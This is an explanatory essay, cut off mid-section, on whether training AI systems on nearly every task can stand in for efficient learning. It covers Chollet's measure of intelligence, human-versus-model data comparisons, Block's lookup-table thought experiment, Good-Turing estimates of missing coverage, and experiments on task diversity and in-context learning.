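# Training on nearly every task as a substitute for efficient learning

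## The question, and two meanings of learning efficiency

Machine-learning systems need far more data than people do to learn a skill. Developers compensate by training a single system on trillions of words and on practice tasks from law, medicine, programming and many other fields. Researchers disagree about how far this method can go. A system that has practiced nearly every task it will be given may be as good, for practical purposes, as one that learns quickly, or it may keep failing at unfamiliar tasks because it learns slowly.

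A small fault in ChatGPT illustrates the disagreement. *Future of AI*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, reports that for a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. It was repeating the answer to a trick question, common on the internet, in which both weigh one kilo. Developers later fixed the fault by treating those particular prompts as special cases. The fix didn't help ChatGPT with other unfamiliar riddles, but anyone who then asked about steel and feathers got the right answer. If developers did the same for every riddle, and then for every kind of question in accounting or engineering, users might not be able to tell the result from a system that worked out the answers for itself.

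### Training, weights and coverage

The model behind a chatbot is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the network a piece of data, such as the opening of a sentence, compares the output with the actual continuation, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the output. It repeats this step an enormous number of times. The text is split into tokens, which are words or parts of words.

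This first phase is called pre-training. Developers then train the model on worked examples from experts and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task repeatedly and a scoring program rewards successful attempts. The model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use.

The training distribution is the range of situations the training data came from, together with how often each occurs. Models tend to be reliable on inputs that resemble the common cases in that range and less reliable elsewhere. The one-kilo riddle was a common case, unlike the ten-kilo variant. Coverage is the share of the tasks a system is used for, weighted by how often they come up, that closely resemble tasks it was trained on. Developers can make a system more competent by raising its coverage, or they can try to build one that needs less preparation for each new task.

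### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The best-known argument for caring about the second approach is Chollet (2019), *On the Measure of Intelligence*. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, observed that AI had inherited two ideas of intelligence. In 1968 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, defined AI as getting machines to perform tasks that would require intelligence in a person. Under a rival definition, which goes back to Minsky's contemporary John McCarthy, AI means getting machines to do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". Chollet linked these definitions to the psychologist Raymond Cattell's distinction between crystallized intelligence, meaning stored knowledge and skill, and fluid intelligence, the ability to handle problems without a stored method.

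Chollet sided with the second idea and defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. The definition has four ingredients:

- **Scope** is the set of tasks over which one measures the system.
- **Priors** are what the system knows about a task before it encounters it.
- **Experience** is the new and relevant information it then receives about the task.
- **Generalization difficulty** is how far the situations in the test depart from those the system has already seen.

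Chollet's full formula draws on algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A simplified form keeps the main relationships:

intelligence ≈ average, over the tasks in scope, of (skill reached × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

If two programs both reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, but one used 10 units of priors and experience and the other used 1,000, their scores are 0.045 and 0.00045. An ordinary benchmark would rank them equally because it records only skill. If a program's training data already contained every test situation, the generalization difficulty is zero, so its score is zero however well it performs.

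Chollet wrote that unlimited priors or training data let developers "buy" skill, which hides how well the system generalizes. He thinks people misread such systems because skill is good evidence of intelligence in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used some general ability to learn it. A chess program may have become strong through a method that would be useless for anything else.

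But Chollet also conceded that skill at a task is the right measure of success when the task, as specified, is all that anyone wants from the system. It falls short when the system has to deal with situations its makers did not plan for. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, a guide to the puzzle tests that grew out of the 2019 paper, similarly accepts the automation of most economically valuable work as a useful goal but not as a measure of intelligence. So the definition leaves open how much a low score matters in practice, which depends on how often unplanned situations arise.

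In 2026 Chollet nearly stated the case for coverage outright. He wrote in an online post that people have trouble telling fluid intelligence from knowledge because, with enough preparation, "memorized templates become a solid substitute for on-the-fly adaptation". The quotation comes second-hand from *The Preparation Trap*, an entry on a blog that an AI system writes. The entry sensibly adds that the difference between preparation and intelligence matters only on tasks the preparation doesn't cover.

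### How large the data gap is

In a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel estimated how much more data frontier models train on than people do. Patel assumed that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. That makes roughly 210 million words over 18 years of 16-hour days, which Patel rounds to 200 million tokens. Patel says frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference close to a million-fold, though the division gives that figure only near the top of the range. The table also shows the comparison when counting everything a person sees, hears and feels, which Patel puts at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens.

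| What counts as the person's data | Person's tokens | Model's tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 200 million | 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |
| Words only | 200 million | 10 trillion | 50,000 |
| All the senses, low estimate | 10 billion | 200 trillion | 20,000 |
| All the senses, higher estimate | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 100 |

Writers disagree about whether sensory input should count as part of a child's training data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay that attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons, argues that a child learns most of what a word means from sight, touch and movement before attaching the label. It estimates that a child's non-verbal data may match or exceed a frontier model's entire training set. Patel replies that people born blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the billions of sensory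 tokens cannot be the main source of that intelligence. The writer Gwern makes the same observation in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* and considers another explanation, that children choose what to learn about while models train on whatever they are given. Such active learning could in theory account for the whole gap, but what children choose to explore does not look informative enough.

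Evolution is the other obvious omission, since people arrive with a great deal built in. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018) that shows how much people rely on what they bring to a task. The experimenters disguised the cues that human players use in a simple platform game, for instance by turning recognisable objects into plain blocks and by hiding which surfaces could bear weight. When the main object cues were masked together, the time people needed to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. The same change hardly affected a learning program that had never used most of those cues. People new to the game were therefore drawing on prior knowledge, though the experiment cannot separate what evolution supplied from what they had learned in childhood.

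Patel doubts that evolution can explain the whole difference. The genome is at most 3 gigabytes (under one if each of its three billion base pairs carries two bits), while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. Evolution could have passed on good learning rules and good drives, but the genome is too small to hold the equivalent of a trained network.

Size might also matter, since larger models need less data to reach the same accuracy. Patel counts about 100 trillion connections in the brain against some 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model. The usual guide to this trade-off is the Chinchilla scaling law, an empirical formula for a model's prediction error:

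error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When developers split their computing budget optimally, the two fractions are similar in size. With an infinitely large model, the first fraction would vanish, so the second could grow by a factor of about 1.8 with no loss of accuracy. Because the second fraction shrinks so slowly as data accumulate, this would reduce the data needed by a factor of only 8 or 9, which is close to the tenfold saving that Patel cites but far smaller than the gap of thousands or more. A reader commenting at the Dwarkesh Podcast objected that a small fall in prediction error might still bring a large jump in the ability to learn, and the formula cannot rule this out.

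Another commenter noticed a more basic problem. People are much worse than language models at predicting the next token, so the division compares the inputs of two learners that end up with different abilities. An 18-year-old who has encountered 200 million words cannot draft contracts in a dozen languages. Part of the million-fold excess in data gives the models a breadth that no person has.

Developers have also had little reason to use less data, because text has been plentiful and adding new text is usually more worthwhile than trying to learn more from old text. Researchers who try to reduce the amount of data a system needs can reduce it a lot. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program that simulates possible moves using a model of the game it has learned, reached an average score above the human baseline on a set of Atari video games after about two hours of real-time play on each.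 It used more computation on every frame to do this, and it still did badly at some games in which rewards are rare and exploration takes a long time.

Together, these corrections shrink the headline figure by a lot, perhaps by several powers of ten, but they do not remove the gap. In a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a test that avoids most of the accounting. Any known general-purpose learning program would get 18 years of varied experience in virtual worlds, books and videos, then 30 hours of driving practice. Byrnes argued that no existing program would then drive competently, because otherwise somebody would have built driverless cars that way. The essay's author agreed that some ideas are still missing but disputed how exotic they will turn out to be.

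### Two students

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, illustrated the gap with an example of two students in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The first student wants to be the best at competitive programming and practises for 10,000 hours, solving every available problem and memorizing every technique. The second practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first student but are even more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate more.

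Sutskever used the comparison to explain why models can do very well on tests but, in ordinary use, fix a programming bug by bringing back an earlier one. He did not think evolution could explain the human advantage in mathematics and programming, which people learn from little data, because both are too recent. It might explain why people see and move so well, since their ancestors did both for hundreds of millions of years.

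The 10,000-hour student loses out because a career consists of things other than programming contests, and a human life is too short to practise each of them for 10,000 hours. The analogy is limited here because developers can give a model the equivalent of 10,000 hours in one field after another, and then run as many copies as they like. If they covered most of what a career contains, the classmate would have an advantage only in the rest.

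### Efficiency in training and efficiency in use

The comparisons so far concern efficiency in training, which is how little data a system needs to acquire a skill while its weights are being adjusted. A separate property, efficiency in use, is how few examples or actions the finished system needs to master something new with its weights fixed.

Language models need a lot of data to train, but once trained they often learn new things from very little. After trillions of tokens of training, a frontier model can pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example or use a new programming interface after reading the manual once. In this kind of learning, called in-context learning, the new material is in the model's input and changes the intermediate results of its computation but not its weights. EfficientZero V2 is roughly the opposite. It learns a game from only two hours of play, but once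 training ends and its weights are frozen, it cannot learn a different one.

Slow training can even produce a network that learns new tasks quickly. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) compared ordinary neural networks with networks trained by meta-learning, a procedure with two loops. In the outer loop, a training program adjusts the network's weights over many related tasks. In the inner loop, the network is given one new task and must learn it from what it has just seen, using its memory. The ordinary networks could learn almost anything but needed a lot of data. After the long outer loop, the meta-trained networks needed very little data, but only for tasks within the domain they were trained on.

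That restriction makes the case for coverage uncertain. If broad training yields quick learning only near the tasks it included, developers have to train on nearly every task. They need much less than full coverage if the quick learning spreads further as training gets broader, because the model can then learn the remaining tasks quickly by itself.

Chollet's formula counts both stages. When a finished model faces a new puzzle, everything relevant it learned in training counts as priors, so moving data from "experience" to "priors" does not improve the score. A company that uses the model for a job will not care how much data it needed or how that data was divided between the stages, provided the developer has already paid for it.

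### Three routes to general ability

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished two routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. On the task-based route, developers optimise a system for each task separately. On the generalization-based route, a system learns new tasks with little or no specific training by reusing what it learned elsewhere. Ngo treats these as ends of a spectrum. He expected the task-based route to achieve a lot wherever data are plentiful, as in driving and perhaps in much of medicine, law and mathematics. But he thought it would be impractical for some jobs, such as running a company. Each decision a chief executive makes depends on the state of the firm and the world around it, there are few chief executives to learn from, and nobody can simulate the job faithfully. Ngo expected systems that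 can generalize to arrive well before anyone could train a system directly for such work.

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was more optimistic about the task-based route. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described a future of "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform some task, none of them an all-purpose mind. The proposal depends on treating research and development as tasks too. Once AI can do those, it can produce a new service whenever somebody needs one. In slides for a workshop that January, Drexler wrote, "Automated service development is general intelligence". In this picture, each service may be narrow and heavily trained, while the ability to acquire new skills belongs to the industry that builds them. Four years later, in *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that the abstract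 model fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated.

Chollet's view is the furthest from this. In an interview with Patel, he said that people are born knowing very little but are unusual in their capacity to learn efficiently and adapt to things they have never seen. A collection of trained skills, however large, lacks that capacity. Sutskever similarly imagines superintelligence as something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job by doing it. Drexler could accept much of this as a description of people and still deny that a useful AI system has to work the same way. The disagreement is about how much of the world's work developers can't prepare for, and how quickly they can extend the preparation when something new turns up.

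### Why the answer matters for risk

People who expect AI to have limited effects often base that view on how poorly it learns. A commenter on Patel's essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast argued that if the learning process is not improving and "there is just more of it", then predictions of machines replacing all work or taking over will not come true. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* uses similar reasoning to reach a milder conclusion, that progress may be slower and more uneven than many expect if capability grows mainly with relevant training data.

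The stronger inference is that a system that learns inefficiently can do only what it has trained for, and that its effects will therefore be small. The last step holds only if the trained tasks make up a small or unimportant part of what people do, and inefficient learning does not establish that. A program that can break into a computer network does the same damage whether it learned from a hundred examples or a hundred million. To the extent that coverage produces the same competence as quick learning would, it also produces the same effects. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, made a related point when he replied to Patel that the models existing methods will produce are going to be transformative anyway, and that a preoccupation with how humans learn distracts from this. Patel agreed that current methods deliver a great deal of value, and added that systems combining that value with human-like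 learning would be "far scarier".

People who agree that current algorithms lack something fundamental can still disagree about how worried to be. Byrnes and Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, both hold this view. Bouchard takes the gap in learning efficiency as evidence that AGI is a long way off, because nobody knows how to close it. Byrnes thinks human-level AI may eventually need very little hardware, an estimate based mainly on how much computation the brain seems to do and much less on how little data it needs.

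If broad coverage of tasks substitutes for efficient learning, the risks and the limits both depend on where coverage fails. It can fail in several ways, and the simplest is a problem nobody has solved. No worked examples exist, so the system has to solve it by recombining what it has learned or by searching.

Opponents pose a different problem because they choose the task. Coverage weights situations by how often they come up, and a system may handle all the common ones. But an opponent will look for a rare one, and a weakness that ordinary users would hit once in a million sessions can then appear in every session.

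Tasks that the system once handled well can change. When a legislature rewrites the tax code or a software company alters its product, a model with fixed weights keeps giving answers that were correct when its training ended.

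## A machine with every answer stored, and the arithmetic of coverage

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a system with total coverage long before anyone could train a large model. The machine he described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) holds an hour-long conversation on any subject by looking up replies that people wrote in advance.

Block devised his imaginary machine as a counterexample to a popular reading of the Turing test. In the test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Many people in AI thought that a machine able to reply sensibly to whatever the judge typed must be intelligent.

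### How the machine works

A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. In Block's story, a very large team of programmers lists every such conversation in which everything one party says makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said.

The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine narrows the list to conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of those. In a smaller version, the programmers store a branching tree with one reply to each thing the judge might type at each point.

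This machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compared the machine to a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Both games look brilliant, but neither is evidence that the person can play chess. Block concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. Chollet's formula gives the machine a score of zero.

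An obvious objection is that the machine couldn't discuss this week's news. Block replied that an intelligent castaway couldn't either, and that the programmers could update the list, though this would be much harder.

### Why nobody could build it

Suppose that a conversation has 50 turns and that 100 sensible remarks are possible at each turn. The number of conversations is then 100^50, or 10^100, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. More careful estimates are far larger. Block considered an objection that assumes 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences in an hour, which makes 10^1,500 conversations. The AI researcher Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, limited the judge to 500 characters at a time, mostly common words, and still counted about 10^367 possible messages per turn. He put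 the whole tree for 50 exchanges at roughly 10^17,500 entries. (Multiplying out his own figures gives even more, 10^18,350.)

Block thought none of this mattered, because a definition of intelligence has to hold in every logically possible case. He also suggested that programmers might find tricks to save memory, especially if the machine only had to do as well as an ordinary, easily distracted person. But he accepted that these would only postpone the explosion in size, since "the whole point of the machine is to substitute memory for intelligence".

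In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) accepted that a machine with every answer stored is logically possible and calculated what physics allows. English text carries about one bit of information per character, or five bits per word. About 2^L plausible conversations therefore carry L bits, and a table that stores S bits can handle conversations of only about log2(S) bits.

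For S, Shieber used a very generous limit on what the entire universe could store. He assumed one bit for every region about 10^-35 meters across, the smallest scale at which anything could store information. This gives 10^184 bits, which he rounded up to 10^200. The base-2 logarithm of 10^200 is a little under 670, so the table can cover only about 670 characters, or roughly 140 words. People say that much in less than a minute. Even if the universe could store 10^1,200 bits, the limit would be only about 800 words.

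But a judge hears only a few conversations, and a small table might contain exactly those. To address this, Shieber treated the conversations as a random sample. If a machine does well in three quarters of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, the chance that it could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations is about 1 in 10^27. A table covering half of them would still be impossibly large, so the machine must be producing its replies in some other way. The argument fails if the questions are predictable. As Shieber noted, a demonstration in which the questioner keeps to topics the program was built for shows nothing about its general capacity.

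Supplementary calculations for a follow-up paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014), also include the time a stored reply needs to travel from a distant part of the table. This reduces the longest test a lookup machine could pass to about 27 seconds. For a table one mile in radius storing a terabit per cubic centimeter, the limit is under 6 seconds.

The same formula gives a much tighter limit for a real language model. Patel put frontier models at around 5 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, they hold about 8 × 10^13 bits, so a lookup table of that size could cover only 46 bits of text, or about nine words. A model that can talk sensibly for several pages about any topic a user raises must therefore compute its replies from something far more compact than a list of them.

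That conclusion is weaker than it may look. A program that fills in the blanks of a million stored templates isn't a lookup table either, and it may still fail when no template fits. Shieber claimed only to have defeated Block's argument, and left open whether another argument against the Turing test succeeds.

### Is the table really unintelligent?

Other critics disputed Block's verdict on the machine. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that looking up an answer is often the intelligent thing to do. Navigators used precomputed tables so that they wouldn't have to do spherical trigonometry at sea. If Oscar Wilde had spent his nights preparing witty replies to things people might one day say, the jokes would still have been his. On Dennett's view, every clever response requires research and development, and it makes little difference whether someone does that work during the conversation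 or years earlier. A table of good answers would still be the product of an intelligent agent, though it might be hard to identify which one.

McDermott made a more technical argument. He first ruled out a table that people fill in by acting out every conversation, since it would only be a recording of those people. He then assumed that an ordinary computer program could model a person's thinking, apart perhaps from conscious experience. Such a program repeats a loop in which it reads a message, updates its memory, and replies. Compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, often speed up a loop by "unrolling" it, or writing out the repeated steps one after another. If the conversation lasts only an hour, a compiler could in principle unroll the whole program into Block's table, in the form of a gigantic tree of if-statements with a fixed reply at the end of each branch.

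Each step of the conversion leaves the program's behavior unchanged, and McDermott saw no step at which the program would stop being intelligent. He argued that if the original program had beliefs and could reason, then the table has beliefs and can reason too, and Block can't simply assume that it doesn't. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects Block's argument for a different reason, arguing that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

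McDermott's reply assumes that an intelligent program existed to begin with, so it shows that a table could be intelligent but not that every table is. A programmer could shrink the table by replacing thousands of branches that differ only in the judge's name with a single branch and a place to store the name. McDermott thought that small savings like this would not shrink the table much, and that shrinking it enough would require real research into how language and knowledge work.

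A narrower version of Block's point still holds despite these replies. Good answers don't show how a system will do outside the range it was prepared for. When the hour is over, the table has no more replies, whereas Aunt Bertha can keep talking. The physical limits protect only open-ended tests. If an exam has 10,000 possible questions, a developer who knows them can store an answer to each in a small table.

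### Missing mass

Shieber counts every possible conversation equally, but people ask a few things constantly and never say most of what they could. A developer who cares about practical success can therefore ignore nearly all of Block's tree and concentrate on the parts users reach. The useful measure is then the share of real requests that fall outside the training data.

Suppose that every task belongs to some kind, and that each kind has a fixed probability of coming up. After n tasks, the chance that the next one will be of a new kind is the total probability of all the kinds that have not yet appeared, which statisticians call the missing mass.

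It may seem impossible to estimate the frequency of things nobody has seen, but there is a simple method, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking:

missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) ÷ n

Suppose a company logs 10,000 tasks and finds 400 kinds that occur only once. The Good-Turing estimate is 400/10,000, so there is about a 4% chance that the next task is of a new kind. This works because any of the logged tasks could have been the last to arrive. If it had been, it would have been new only if no other task in the log was of the same kind, which is true of 400 of the 10,000.

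The estimate is reliable only if the logged tasks are a random sample of future ones, which they won't be if the company wins different customers next year. It also depends on how finely someone sorts tasks into kinds. If "prepare a tax return" is one kind, the company will soon have seen it, but if every combination of forms, deductions and jurisdictions is a separate kind, new kinds will keep arriving for years. The right level of detail for measuring coverage is the one at which practice on one task of a kind is enough to do the others, and nobody can determine that level from job descriptions.

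### How quickly more data helps

The missing mass always tends to shrink as data accumulate. How fast it does so depends on the long tail, the many kinds that are each rare but together common. A standard way to describe a long tail is a power law, in which the kind at rank r in order of frequency has probability

p(r) = C/r^a

Here C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a is a number greater than 1. The smaller a is, the heavier the tail. The effect of more data follows in three steps:

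1. After n random tasks, the expected number of tasks of the kind at rank r is nC/r^a. Kinds for which this is well above 1 have probably appeared, and kinds for which it is well below 1 probably haven't. The boundary is at the rank R where nC/R^a = 1, so R = (Cn)^(1/a).
2. The missing mass is roughly the total probability of the kinds beyond R. Adding up C/r^a from R onward gives approximately C/(a-1) × R^(-(a-1)).
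3. Since R grows as n^(1/a), the missing mass shrinks as n^(-(a-1)/a).

With a = 2, the exponent is -1/2, so the missing mass falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data. With a = 1.5, it falls in inverse proportion to the cube root.

| a | Missing mass shrinks as | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | n^(-2/3) | 2.8 times as much | 32 times as much |
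| 2 | n^(-1/2) | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1.5 | n^(-1/3) | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.1 | n^(-1/11) | about 2,000 times | 100 billion times |

The company with 10,000 logged tasks fits the third row quite well, because a power law with a = 1.5 would leave it with a missing mass of about 4.4%. It would need a log of 10 million tasks to reduce this to 0.44% just by waiting for more to arrive. Makers of driverless cars have the same problem with rare events on the road.

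Developers don't have to wait for rare kinds to turn up, however. They can look for them and write practice tasks for them. If they knew the full list and worked down it in order of frequency, cutting the missing mass tenfold would take 100 times as many kinds at a = 1.5, and only 10 times as many at a = 2. That's a much smaller increase than random collection would need, but someone has to know which kinds exist, and the rarest are also the hardest to think of in advance.

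### Small gaps in long tasks

With a 1% gap in coverage, the chance of meeting an unfamiliar step grows with the length of the job. If the system has 99% coverage at each step and the steps are independent, the chance that it meets no unfamiliar step in a 30-step job is 0.99^30, or about 74%. For a 100-step job, it is about 37%.

To complete 99% of the 30-step jobs, the system needs about 99.97% coverage at each step, which leaves a gap about one thirtieth as large as at 99% coverage. By the power-law formula, this takes 900 times as much data at a = 2 and 27,000 times as much at a = 1.5. Going from a system that usually finishes a long job to one that almost always does can therefore require far more data than building the first version did.

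The 74% figure assumes that one unfamiliar step ruins the job. If the system notices and repairs half of its failures, the chance of finishing rises to 86%. Assuming that steps are independent is also pessimistic. Unfamiliar steps probably cluster, with an unusual client bringing several at once and most jobs containing none. For the same average coverage per step, more jobs would then succeed, though those that fail would tend to go wrong in several places.

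### Why it pays to memorize rare cases

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Vitaly Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical explanation of why memorization may be necessary for near-optimal accuracy when data have a long tail, though people often treat it as a defect in a learning system. Under Feldman's informal definition, a learning program memorizes an example's label if the trained model predicts that label, but would be unlikely to do so if that example were left out of the training data.

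A program that learns to name birds from photographs might have only one picture of some rare species in its training set. The picture resembles nothing else there, so the program can't infer the name from a general rule. The label might be a mistake, or the picture might be the program's only example of a species that users will photograph again. In data with a long tail, ignoring these isolated examples lowers accuracy, because enough of them represent cases that will recur. Feldman attributes the difficulty mainly to the shortage of data about rare cases, and less to wrong labels.

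The Good-Turing method can also estimate how many future tasks a program would fail if it disregarded the kinds of task it has seen only once. Those kinds make up a share of future tasks roughly equal to twice the number of kinds seen exactly twice, divided by n. If the company's log has 70 kinds that appear twice, the share is 140/10,000, or 1.4%. The program would fail on that 1.4% as well as on the 4% that is new.

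*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first empirical check of Feldman's theory on language tasks. As the theory predicts, removing the most strongly memorized training examples reduced a model's accuracy more than removing the same number at random. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes later mathematical work that reaches a similar conclusion about examples that have nothing in common with the rest. The survey cautions that nobody knows how far these results extend to more typical datasets, and that memorization can be harmful when many labels are wrong.

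But one example is often too few. Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often some 4,000 concepts appeared in five large collections of captioned images and compared the counts with how well 34 models handled each concept. Accuracy rose by about the same amount each time a concept became ten times as common, so steady improvement required exponentially more examples. The models also did much worse on a new test of rare concepts than on a standard one.

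Those image models are several generations old, and their accuracy figures are a poor guide to current systems. The pattern still shows a weakness in the arithmetic above, which counts a kind as covered once it has appeared. If competence builds gradually with repetition, a system will fail more often than we would predict from its missing mass.

### What changes when tasks share structure

The calculations so far assume that a system always fails on a kind of task it hasn't seen, and that practice on one kind doesn't help with another. Both assumptions are true of Block's table, which is useless once a conversation differs from the stored ones by even one word, but they describe a trained network poorly.

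Suppose each office task combines one of 1,000 operations, such as summarizing or checking for errors, with one of 1,000 types of document. That makes a million kinds of task, but only 2,000 parts. A system that has to practice every combination needs at least a million examples, while one that can learn the parts separately and combine them might need only a few thousand. Missing mass still matters for the second system, but it applies to the parts. A task with three parts, each of which is new 1% of the time, contains something new about 3% of the time.

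Some evidence suggests that networks can do this. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument to combinations. It proves that, for a simple linear model, memorizing rare features can help with test cases that combine them in ways absent from the training data. Experiments with small neural networks showed a similar effect, though its strength depended on the network's design.

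A follow-up to the image-model study, *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer et al., 2025), supports the same conclusion. Wiedemer and colleagues tested a model that matches pictures to captions, using pictures of objects that had never appeared together in its training data. They could predict its accuracy on these pictures from how often each object had appeared individually. The model was recombining what it had learned, but it still needed plenty of examples of each object.

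Shared structure can also mislead a system, as it did when ChatGPT answered the riddle about ten kilos of steel. A system can therefore fail at a task that its training seems to cover.

A simple correction brings transfer into the arithmetic. If a system can handle a fraction s of the kinds it has never seen, weighted by how often they come up, its failure rate from unfamiliar tasks is

failure rate = missing mass × (1 - s)

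With a missing mass of 4% and no transfer, the company's system fails on 4% of its tasks. If it can work out three quarters of the new ones, it fails on 1%. To get the same improvement from coverage alone, the company would need 16 times as much data at a = 2 and 64 times as much at a = 1.5. If s also rises as the range of training tasks gets wider, each new kind of task both shrinks the missing mass and improves the system's chances on the tasks still missing. The formula doesn't determine whether s rises, so finding out requires experiments that vary the number of training tasks and test on held-out ones.

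## Experiments on whether many training tasks produce a general learner

Researchers can control exactly how many tasks a system trains on by using small models and artificial problems. They train one network on a few tasks and another on thousands, then give both a task that neither has seen. If only the second network can learn it from a handful of examples, training on a greater variety of tasks has made the network learn new ones more efficiently.

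### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, ran this experiment with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each task was a linear regression problem with a hidden list of eight numbers, w. An input is another list of eight numbers, x, and the output is

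y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + w₈x₈ + noise

The network receives up to 16 inputs in a row from the same task and predicts each output from the examples before it. To predict them accurately, it must infer w from those examples, so this tests in-context learning.

Raventós and colleagues drew a fixed number of hidden lists at random and trained a network only on those, with fresh inputs and noise every time. They then tested the network on hidden lists it had never encountered. The problem is simple enough that they could calculate the best possible predictions and compare the network with two ideal predictors.

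The lookup predictor (dMMSE in the paper) has every training task stored and assumes that no others exist. It averages the stored lists, giving more weight to those that fit the examples so far:

weight of a stored list ∝ exp(-(its total squared error on the examples) ÷ 2σ²)

Here σ², the variance of the noise, was 0.25. If one stored list has a total squared error of 0.5 and another has 2.5, their weights are in the ratio e^-1 to e^-5, so the better list counts about 55 times as much. No method can do better on the training tasks.

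Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, estimates w from the examples alone. If w were a single number, the estimate would be

w ≈ (sum of x × y) ÷ (sum of x² + σ²)

With one example, x = 1 and y = 2, ridge regression gives an estimate of 2/1.25 = 1.6. The estimate is below 2 because some of the output may be noise. Ridge regression needs no stored tasks, and no method does better on new tasks drawn at random.

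With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's error closely matched the lookup predictor's. The network did very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, its predictions approached those of ridge regression. The lookup predictor also improves with more tasks, because one of its stored tasks is then likely to be close to the new one. But the network improved much faster, so a denser set of stored tasks can't explain its success.

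The change in behavior was clearest when Raventós and colleagues trained the network for longer without adding tasks. Extra training made the network more like the lookup predictor when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, but above that threshold it made the network more like ridge regression and improved its results on new tasks.

Training pushes a network to minimize its error on a finite list of tasks, and the lookup predictor does that best. Yet networks above the threshold did slightly worse than the lookup predictor on the training tasks and far better on new ones. Adding layers or making the network wider raised the threshold, probably because a larger network has more room to store tasks. Weight decay, a training penalty that keeps the weights small, lowered it. A smaller network had a threshold of only about 2,900 tasks. The number of training tasks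 needed before a network can learn new ones therefore depends on the network and how it is trained, and a larger model may need a greater variety of tasks.

Every test task was new to this network, since a random list of eight real numbers essentially never repeats, yet the network handled nearly all of them. Going by missing mass, it should have failed completely. However, every new task was a linear regression with eight inputs and the same amount of noise. A network that behaves exactly like ridge regression will fit a straight line even to data that lie on a curve.

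Louis Kirsch and colleagues had found a similar change in image classification a year earlier, in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022). They turned one collection of handwritten digits into a huge number of tasks by scrambling the pixels and reassigning the labels differently for each task. Networks trained on few tasks memorized them. With more tasks, a network used the examples in its input to identify which training task it had been given. With many more, it could learn unseen tasks from labeled examples, including tasks made from other image collections. This is broader generalization than handling a new list of coefficients, though every task still consisted of matching images to labels.

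### Agents in unfamiliar worlds

DeepMind applied the same approach to exploration and action with its Adaptive Agent, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). It trained the agent with reinforcement learning in a simulated 3D world, where it could generate a practically unlimited number of tasks by changing the layout, the goal and hidden rules for what happened when objects touched. An automatic curriculum selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at each stage of training.

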